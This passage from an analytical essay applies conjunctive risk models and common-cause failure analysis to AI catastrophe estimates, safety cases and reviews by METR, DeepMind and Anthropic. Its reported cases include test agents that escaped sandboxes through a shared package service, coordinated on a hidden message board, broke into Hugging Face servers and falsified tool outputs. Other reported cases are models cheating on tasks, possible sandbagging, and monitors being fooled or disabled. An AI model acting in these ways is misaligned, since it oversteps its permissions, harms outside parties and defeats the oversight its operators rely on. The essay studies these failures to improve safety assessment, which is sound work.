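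Grossi has a similar worry about adding a category for unknown ways to survive. Giving it a 50% chance halves the risk to about 3.1%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to about 0.4%. Nobody knows how many unknown stories there are, so Grossi doubts that the total risk can be sensibly estimated.

Another of Grossi's objections, that trying to use one layer of defence can damage the next, matters more for anyone choosing a defence. Suppose a serious accident leads to an attempted ban, and funding for AI research dries up. If someone builds a very powerful system anyway, mostly by letting AI improve itself, people may have only outdated methods for controlling it. The attempted ban would then have made oversight less likely to work. A simple product leaves out this effect because it keeps the other probabilities fixed, so raising the chance of a successful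 ban always lowers the calculated risk.

### A dispute over five stages

A disagreement about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises many of the same points. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, wrote a long reply.

The blogger lists five things that could prevent disaster. There is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, and a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough. If it doesn't, there is a 70% chance that better alignment methods will. If those fail too, there is a 60% chance that people notice dangerous behaviour in time and shut the systems down. If they don't, there is a 20% chance that AI could not defeat humanity anyway. The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or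 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because each probability is explicitly conditional on the earlier safeguards having failed. Harms agrees that reasoning in stages is sometimes right, but doubts that saying "given the earlier failures" is enough to make someone imagine them properly. For example, the failure of ordinary training to make AI safe would be a reason to think the whole problem is harder than expected. Lowering the chance that better methods would work from 70% to 40% for that reason would double the total risk to 5.2%.

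Harms also objects to the blogger's appeal to general uncertainty about each step. His counterexample assumes that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each year of the next century, because 99% feels reasonable for a year nobody knows much about. This gives a 63% chance of destruction over the century. The example also cautions against pessimistic arguments of this kind, since it reaches a frightening number without any evidence about AI.

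The five safeguards concern AI that acts against people's wishes, but other dangers may matter more. Harms points out that people could also use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, or could lose power gradually as AI outcompetes them. The blogger had put the danger from human misuse at 8%, three times the danger that the five stages describe. On those numbers, solving alignment completely would leave most of the risk in place.

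*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds a second route into the formula itself. It gives the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the chance that it then takes over. A takeover ends well only if the AI is well aligned and corrigible (people can correct it). The first route to a bad outcome is therefore a takeover by a misaligned AI, with probability p₃, and the second is a takeover by an aligned AI that nobody can correct, with probability p₄.

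If all four probabilities are 50%, the first route contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total risk of 18.75%. Perfect alignment sets p₃ to zero, which reduces the total by only a third, to 12.5%. Every takeover that would have involved a misaligned AI now involves an aligned one, which may still be impossible to correct. Someone who lists only the first route would miss this and expect perfect alignment to remove all the risk. Preventing takeover would remove all of it, because p₂ is a factor in both routes.

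### Causes that people leave out

All these estimates need an allowance for anything not on the list. The 1978 experiment in *Fault trees*, in which participants barely noticed missing branches, also measured how much too small such allowances are. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each branch would cause. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems.

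People who saw the full diagram gave the "other" branch about 8%. Some participants saw a version without the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. The full-diagram group had given those three branches 39% in total, so the "other" branch should have received about 47%, but it received 14%. In another version, without the battery, the fuel system and other engine faults, it should have received 61% but received 23%. Experienced mechanics also gave the missing causes too little weight.

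*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested several explanations for the effect. A major one is availability. People judge a category partly by how easily they can think of examples, and the diagram doesn't remind them of the causes it omits. Uncertainty about which causes belong in which branch also contributes to the effect.

The exact figures may not carry over to superintelligent AI, which is much less familiar than a car. But the participants presumably knew that cars have batteries, and still allowed too little probability for battery problems when the diagram left them out. This is a reason to doubt both the percentage point or two that Carlsmith first added for other scenarios and Cappelen and colleagues' claim that they have probably not missed much.

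### Two estimates of nuclear terrorism

Similar methods can produce very different estimates of the risk of nuclear terrorism. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller listed 20 barriers that terrorists would have to overcome to obtain nuclear material, build a bomb and set it off. With a 50% chance of getting past each barrier, which Mueller thought generous to the terrorists, they would succeed about once in a million attempts. With a one-in-three chance, they would succeed about once in 3.5 billion. A 2006 mathematical model by Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years for one plausible set of inputs.

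The choice of probabilities explains far more of the gap between Bunn's and Mueller's estimates than the number of attempts does. Bunn's model allows for several groups making repeated attempts, while Mueller's one in a million is for a single attempt, but at those odds terrorists would need more than 300,000 attempts to have a 29% chance of success. If the chance of getting past each of Mueller's 20 barriers were 90% instead of 50%, about one attempt in eight would succeed. Neither figure is obviously absurd for a late barrier, because a group that has already stolen enough uranium and smuggled it across a border is probably well funded and competent.

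The two models also have different implications for defence. In Mueller's list, making any one barrier impassable would end the threat. In Bunn's model, perfect security at every storage site would prevent new thefts of nuclear material, but terrorists could still buy material stolen earlier on the black market or receive it from a willing state.

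## When one cause makes several conditions hold at once

A reactor with two cooling pumps loses its water only if both pumps fail. If each fails 1% of the time and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But the same flood could disable both pumps, or the same technician could fit both with a faulty part. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that it can undo the benefit of a spare.

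In a conjunctive model of a disaster, each barrier's failure is one of the conditions for the disaster. If the barriers can fail from a shared cause, multiplying their separate failure rates makes the disaster look less likely than it is.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta-factor model. It splits each barrier's failure probability, Q, into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that defeat every barrier at once, and the rest comes from causes that affect only one. The chance that two barriers both fail is then approximately:

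((1 − β)Q)² + βQ

If Q is 1% and β is 10%, the first term is 0.9% × 0.9%, or about 0.8 in 10,000. The second is 10% of 1%, or 10 in 10,000. The total is about 11 in 10,000, about eleven times what it would be if the barriers failed independently. Shared causes account for more than nine tenths of the double failures, although they produce a tenth of each barrier's failures.

| Barriers, each failing 1% of the time | Chance that all fail, per 10,000 |
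|---|---|
| Two, with no shared failures | 1 |
| Two, with 10% of failures shared | 10.8 |
| Three, with 10% of failures shared | 10.0 |
| Two, with 1% of failures shared | 2.0 |

Adding a third barrier that is vulnerable to the same cause barely reduces the risk, but making the original two less alike, so that they share only 1% of their failures, cuts it by about four fifths.

The beta-factor model ignores causes that defeat some barriers but not others. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the American nuclear regulator, therefore recommends a method based on records of how often failures involved one component, two components or more. It still allows the beta-factor model where such data are scarce. They are scarce for AI, so any β for an AI system's safeguards is a guess.

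Components tend to fail together if they share a design, manufacturer, environment, working conditions or maintenance. The handbook's example is a 1998 failure at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee. Some of the plant's backup feedwater pumps were driven by electric motors and others by steam turbines, so losing one source of power would not stop them all. But all the pumps had packing, the material that seals a pump's shaft, and it failed on both kinds.

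Such cases seem to be rare. The NRC found no similar failure across different kinds of feedwater pump in its records for 2006 to 2020, and it advises analysts to treat the possibility as an uncertainty instead of calculating it. That is reasonable for pumps, which fail by accident. But an attacker may look for the shared part, so a β estimated from accidents could be far too low.

### The Hugging Face break-in

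In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without internet access and intended the agents to work separately. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

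Several of the barriers depended on a single internal service called Artifactory, from which the agents could install software packages. Many workloads shared the same login for it, and it could reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls correctly blocked the agents from going online directly, so the agents went through Artifactory instead. They also used it to leave messages for one another, and flaws in it gave some of them administrator rights. Weaknesses in one service therefore helped the agents get past the restrictions on internet access, communication and privileges, which had looked like separate conditions for an attacker to meet.

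Another shared cause was the purpose of the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company wanted to know what its models could do, so it ran them without the same safeguards it gives customers. The missing safeguards included instructions to stay within bounds, filters for dangerous activity and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI also did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning during these tests.

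The people in charge also missed chances to stop it. One team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. After the agents' activity crashed Artifactory in early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the known flaws and rebuilt the service. The leaders of that response did not realize how important the message board was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were online and exchanging messages again.

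Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Losing the separation between agents therefore weakened the remaining barriers, since a password or flaw found by one agent became available to hundreds. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, but that was little protection when the agents could share whatever worked.

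OpenAI calls the break-in "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents away from their assigned goals. The company's own evidence suggests it was less of a coincidence than that. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the board. So impossible tasks and persistence helped bring about the contact between agents. Some of the agents had also trained while an earlier message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded both improvising ways to communicate and probing infrastructure.

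Most of what is known about the failed safeguards comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues had access to more than a thousand transcripts, but their task did not include checking OpenAI's report or its planned fixes.

### A simulation of five stages

After the break-in, Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026) built a conjunctive model of such incidents in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*. In the model, an agent first takes a forbidden shortcut to a better score, which researchers call reward hacking. It then escapes containment, gains usable access, for example with a password, keeps that access long enough to act, and avoids detection until it affects something outside.

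The model ran 100,000 times for each of four sets of safeguards. Each run drew random values for the agent's capability, the pressure to score well, the difficulty of the task and the strength of each control. With weak controls, 2.50% of runs ended in an incident. Strong network isolation alone reduced this to 1.87%, strong monitoring alone to 1.09%, and a layered set of four strong controls to 0.30%.

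All the inputs are assumptions, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real incidents occur. The ranking also depends heavily on how the model works. Monitoring beats isolation, probably because it affects two stages instead of one. The layered version strengthens every control, and in this model a stronger control can only lower the risk, so layering was certain to rank first. Ozer and colleagues checked the result by varying every coefficient by up to 25%. Layering had the lowest rate in all 300 trials, but that doesn't test whether the equations have the right form.

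The equations also never give a stage a probability of exactly zero. The model can therefore compare ways of weakening conditions, but it can't show what would happen if a designer removed one.

Capability influences the result most because it enters four of the five stages. The table shows the effect, calculated from the published equations, of raising capability from 0.4 to 0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1, with every other input held at its average.

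| Stage | Weak controls, capability 0.4 | Weak controls, capability 0.8 | Layered controls, capability 0.4 | Layered controls, capability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 28% | 43% | 28% | 43% |
| Escape | 41% | 62% | 25% | 44% |
| Usable access | 37% | 54% | 19% | 31% |
| Persistence | 26% | 38% | 17% | 26% |
| Detection failure | 75% | 75% | 33% | 33% |
| All five | 0.8% | 4.1% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

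With the more capable agent, each of the first four probabilities rises by only about half under weak controls, but the total risk rises fivefold. Under layered controls, the total rises sevenfold. Layering is still much better at either level of capability. But the risk with layered controls and the more capable agent is 0.5%, not far below the 0.8% with weak controls and the less capable agent, so the increase in capability cancels most of the reduction in risk from layering.

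Real systems may be riskier than the simulation by Ozer and colleagues suggests. The simulation draws the strength of each control separately, but they warn that one misconfiguration could weaken isolation, passwords and monitoring together, much as Artifactory did at OpenAI. The simulation therefore probably makes layering look too effective. It also assumes that capability doesn't help an agent avoid detection, but in July the agents did extensive research on falsifying their own records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although the falsifications were all small in scale.

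### How a chain loses its margin

The same effect can occur in any chain whose conditions depend on capability. Suppose a disaster requires six conditions, each with a 20% chance given the earlier ones. The chance of disaster is then 0.0064%, or about 1 in 16,000. If a new model doubles the chance of one condition, the chance of disaster also doubles. If it doubles the chance of all six, the chance of disaster rises 64-fold, to 0.41%. Making every condition more likely in this way raises the risk by a larger factor when the chain is longer.

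A developer who argues that a model is safe because it lacks several necessary abilities therefore needs to know whether those abilities tend to improve together. The skills that mattered in July seem closely related. An agent that is better at finding software flaws can use that skill to leave its sandbox, gain higher privileges and enter another company's servers.

OpenAI has some direct evidence that several conditions can become easier to meet at the same time. During one training run that contributed to the main model in the break-in, out-of-bounds probing and serious unauthorised communication both became more frequent. Participation in the message board also varied with how much reasoning OpenAI allowed the agents, so a larger reasoning budget can matter even if the model stays the same. These measurements don't show how much each barrier weakened. OpenAI expects many other models,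 including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

A condition that doesn't depend on the agent's capability limits the damage. If an agent can reach a dangerous system only when a person physically connects a cable, better hacking skills don't help it get in unless it can also persuade someone to connect the cable. Six barriers that all rely on the agent being unable to find a software flaw offer much less protection than six independent barriers would.

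### When more layers still help

Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company noticed the intrusion with its own detection system. Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July. The mistakes that delayed OpenAI did not delay Hugging Face, because it had different staff and software. Hugging Face detected the intrusion too late to prevent it, but had replaced some of the stolen passwords before OpenAI got in touch.

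The safeguards that OpenAI left out might also have helped, because they work in different ways. In early experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for customers could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. The company calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it ran both checks after the breach, and it had already used findings from the investigation to improve its monitors.

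Detection is itself conjunctive, because it is useful only if the monitor is running, the alert reaches someone who understands it, and that person stops the agents. On 27 June the response failed even though the alert worked. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so a responder who is unsure no longer leaves the agents running.

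OpenAI has also added two layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one around the wider group of computers. The extra protection from the second layer depends on what the two have in common. If both make an exception for the same service, an agent that takes over that service may get past both.

OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from this research environment. The rebuild in early July had fixed particular flaws, but the agents found another almost immediately. Removing the service closed every route through it, including any undiscovered ones, although agents could still look for routes elsewhere.

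## Loss of control over AI: is each listed condition necessary?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI developers borrowed the format from older safety-critical industries, and some now use it to argue that their models won't escape human control. They can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it has no tendency to try, or that safeguards would stop it. In each case, the developer denies one condition in a conjunctive risk model. If that condition is necessary and is in fact absent, the developer needs no other argument.

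### Stealth and situational awareness

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case, an argument that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro is unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument with two branches. The first is that, to cause severe harm, a misaligned AI needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. If both branches are right, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

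The logic is valid, but only because the first branch makes both abilities necessary. If severe harm requires awareness but not stealth, a model with awareness and no stealth would fit the second branch, since it lacks one of the two abilities, but it could still cause severe harm.

| What severe harm actually requires | Model lacks only stealth | Model lacks only awareness | Model lacks both |
|---|---|---|---|
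| Both abilities | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Awareness only | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Stealth only | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
| Neither | Possible | Possible | Possible |

DeepMind tested for both stealth and situational awareness, so if critics show that stealth is unnecessary for loss of control, the argument can still rest on situational awareness. The awareness tests would then have to support it alone.

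The argument also depends on how much stealth the developer says severe harm requires. It is easier to show that a model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans than to show that it has no stealth at all, but it is harder to show that severe harm requires that much stealth than to show that it requires some.

The six members of Barrett's team each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind beyond clarifying the main claim and inviting comments on a draft. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of people who write safety cases for their own products. They praised DeepMind for being unusually explicit about the structure of its argument and some of its weaknesses. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant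 it only as research, but they judged it by the standards of a deployment decision.

DeepMind supports the stealth requirement with an analogy to employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model, case study or data to support this argument. For the awareness requirement, DeepMind cites two earlier works. The reviewers read these as supporting only the weaker claim that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, not the claim that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm.

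### Whether accidents are counterexamples

The reviewers also offer two counterexamples to the stealth requirement. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth. Barrett and colleagues attribute the damage to access to a powerful system and the failure of ordinary controls.

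Only the CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm. DeepMind's paper did not define the term, so the reviewers set the threshold at losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million. In other work, DeepMind had reserved the term for incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and even the CrowdStrike outage might not meet that standard.

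Both cases were also accidents, while DeepMind's claim concerns an AI that acts against its developer's intentions. When DeepMind says that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, it presumably means that they cannot do so deliberately. The CrowdStrike outage, if it was severe, disproves the literal premise but not this narrower one. A saboteur has to find a fault that will do great damage and pass the checks, without revealing the plan. Famous accidents also make sabotage look easier than it is, because few people hear about the faulty updates that testers caught or that did no harm.

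However, the accidents weaken the case for requiring so much stealth. Suppose an AI had written CrowdStrike's update and included the same fault on purpose. The file would have been the same, so any check of the file that missed the mistake would also have missed the sabotage. The AI would have had to hide its intention only until the update went out, which is much easier than deceiving colleagues for months. In a case like Knight Capital's, discovering the sabotage an hour later would hardly matter.

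Accidents caused by people are weaker evidence against the awareness requirement. An engineer can crash millions of computers without meaning to, but an AI that wants to crash them has to recognise that it is working on a real update and not a test. An AI could also do serious damage without wanting to, in pursuit of another goal, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did while working on a test.

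A safety case can reasonably leave out mistakes, but it then supports a narrower conclusion than "this model cannot cause severe harm". Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's argument was meant to cover mistakes. Anthropic's latest risk report explicitly excludes "honest mistakes", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### Whether the model lacks either ability

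The reviewers judged DeepMind's tests by asking whether the results would be more likely if a given claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. Their verdicts on situational awareness were the same.

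The reviewers had several reasons for the difference. The awareness tests covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested. A deployed model might have tools or accumulated context that the tested one did not. DeepMind also did not prove that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The ratings are the reviewers' judgements, and they gave no numerical estimates because they considered the necessary probabilities too subjective.

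Even when there is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, it may gain that ability later. Situational awareness makes an AI product more useful, so, as Barrett and colleagues point out, the developer is working to give the model an ability it must lack for the safety argument to hold. They think a safety case should specify what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

They also describe how two models could cause harm in sequence. The first weakens the company's safety systems, either on purpose or because employees rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. The first might not need much stealth if the damage comes from careless reliance, and the second might need less than usual because the defences are already weaker. Testing either model under normal oversight could therefore miss the danger.

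### Anthropic's earlier reports

Anthropic has taken a different approach, listing pathways to catastrophe and arguing that each contributes little risk. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, discusses the pilot, which covered Claude Opus 4. The pilot took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative pathways. The usual approach of relying on capability, alignment or control had proved inadequate for current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

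In that pilot, Anthropic (2025) found strong reassurance against harms that would require long, reliable execution without detection, but less against one-off harmful actions. Similarly, a single accepted change was enough to cause the CrowdStrike outage. METR (2025) summarises Anthropic's conclusion as a "very low but not negligible" risk in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

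Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, based on four general claims. The model's training was relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Its alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of its behaviour, found no evidence of such goals. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from that assessment. Its limited ability to reason opaquely and carry out complex long-term plans made ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards. The second claim depends on the third, because finding no evidence of bad goals is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them.

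METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion and with three of the four claims, but rates the fourth, that the model cannot hide its goals, as "uncertain". METR suspected that the model could recognise artificial tests. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, such as cheating in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks.

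METR also found little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after a follow-up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

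Anthropic assessed eight pathways separately, but METR found that relying on the same alignment assessment weakened the arguments about three of them. If the model can recognise tests, all three arguments become weaker at once.

METR added that it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use with no major incident. That experience is useful evidence about harms that appear quickly, but not about a hidden flaw meant to help some future model. Anthropic had the right to veto the review. METR reports that it reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training, and that this did not affect its main conclusions.

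### The August 2026 model

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lays out the structure of the argument more explicitly. It covers models as of 15 July, mainly Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2.

The eight pathways are the same as before. In two of them, an AI undermines safety research, either by holding back effort or by targeted sabotage. In another two, it helps future misaligned models by hiding backdoors in code or poisoning their training data. In two more, it copies itself out of the company and operates on its own, or keeps running inside the company without permission. In the last two, it undermines research at other large AI developers or decisions in major governments.

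Anthropic divides the total risk into three terms:

total risk = listed pathways + unlisted pathways + deliberately engineered misalignment

The first two terms cover unintended misalignment, and the third covers misalignment that a person or an AI creates on purpose.

For the listed pathways, Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is the kind it has reason to believe exists. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, affecting a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. The risk from each kind is the probability that it is present, multiplied by the expected harm if it is and by the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

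| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it is present | Expected harm if present | Share that safeguards fail to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No estimate | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by the harm | Low when multiplied by the probability | Low |

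This model is conjunctive within each row and disjunctive between rows. To show that the total is low, Anthropic needs at least one small factor in every row, and the other two terms must also be small. Perfect safeguards would remove the risk in all three rows, while proving that there is no pervasive misalignment would remove it only in the second.

For the unlisted pathways, Anthropic argues that its threat modelling is sufficient. METR had accepted a similar argument in March, when it agreed that low risk across the eight pathways indicated low sabotage risk overall. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but doesn't think that dealing with eight dangers rules out the rest, because a company's preparations for dangers it has thought about are a poor guide to how it would cope with one it hasn't. His main example is the trouble at OpenAI that led to the Hugging Face break-in, where much of the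 harm was incidental to the agents' goals, while Anthropic's pathways mostly describe deliberate harm. METR's verdict came before those events, so it doesn't answer this objection.

Anthropic argues that engineered misalignment carries little risk because someone would have to both insert a capable backdoor without detection and want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz doubts that wanting a catastrophe is necessary, because a person could introduce a flaw for a lesser purpose and get a much worse result than intended.

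### The claim that supports the others

Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight the company uses to evaluate and control them. Its evidence is that models are poor at reasoning opaquely, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively.

Many of the other claims depend on the claim that models cannot hide misalignment. If that is true, finding no misalignment is good evidence that little exists, and safeguards will probably catch whatever does. Otherwise, both conclusions are doubtful.

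An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that, if the first claim is true, there is a 2% chance of severe pervasive misalignment and safeguards would fail to prevent 30% of the resulting harm. These multiply to 0.6%. If the claim is false, suppose the figures are 10% and 90%, which multiply to 9%. Someone who is 90% sure of the claim should average the two cases:

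0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.44%

So a one-in-ten chance that the claim is false more than doubles the risk and accounts for over 60% of the total. Working out the second and third claims more carefully would do little about this, but better evidence for the first would help more.

Such evidence is hard to get, because a model with strong covert capabilities could conceal them during testing. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but is sceptical of the particular evidence.

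The claim that safeguards would work against reversible harms, other than a model holding back effort on research, depends on another chain of conditions. A misaligned model would probably need to make many attempts, some would happen where Anthropic monitors, the company would detect at least one, and it would then fix the problem. If each of these four steps had a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the safeguards would work about 66% of the time.

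This argument relies heavily on repeated attempts. One of Anthropic's monitors checks a quarter of the potentially impactful actions in common coding tools. If it chose them at random, it would have a 25% chance of checking a single attempt and about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of checking at least one of ten. Anthropic has other monitors, so these are not its real detection rates. But Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in its coverage, and extra attempts by such a model would not carry the same risk of being checked.

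Anthropic's recent record gives mixed evidence about how much it would notice. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. It found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the company did not discover until August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

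The wider scan is evidence that such incidents are rare. But one went unnoticed for months, even though the model had no obvious reason to hide a real attack, since its instructions described a simulation without internet access. A model trying to avoid notice might be harder to find.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another incident, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. These actions bear on Anthropic's claim that known misalignment causes little expected harm, which the company made in the risk report before it had reviewed the transcripts.

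Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" but chose "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz leans towards "medium". Neither rating has a stated probability, so it is hard to say how far apart they are.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) have since reviewed the misalignment section for METR, an outside organization. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* describes the work as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check whether its conclusions followed from the evidence, but not whether Anthropic's tests and monitoring worked as described. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

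### Means, motive and opportunity

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR for its broadest assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They also shared the models' raw written reasoning and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

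METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three conditions for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) specifies that the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

On means, METR found that when progress was easy to check, agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves. On motive, agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

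On opportunity, companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's private notes and brainstorming.

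The companies' best models cannot carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. A plan that requires long reasoning therefore leaves text that a monitor can read, so METR thinks it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool the monitors. But not every evasion requires a long plan. METR's March review of Opus 4.6 mentioned preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 and other recent models might sometimes evade monitoring competently with their written reasoning turned off. The need to write down reasoning therefore hinders a long campaign much more than a brief act of sabotage.

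METR's conclusion about large rogue deployments also depends on the company's response, because it assumes that someone is already investigating or has made the shutdown a high priority. Neither would be true of a small deployment that nobody suspects. A robust rogue deployment is only one way for an AI to cause a catastrophe. An AI could instead poison training data or quietly weaken safety research during its assigned work, without a rogue deployment.

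Companies in the pilot could withdraw without public notice until they approved the release of their information, and they could redact non-public details. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced some decisions. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

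METR did not expect the agents' limits to last long. In its May 2026 assessment, it expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust "in the coming months". It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten that period further. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support this. For the August report, METR had access to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold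 at the point where automation doubles the pace of AI progress. At twice the pace, an inability that would otherwise protect people for a year might last only about six months.

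## Removing a condition from an AI agent, or only making it less likely

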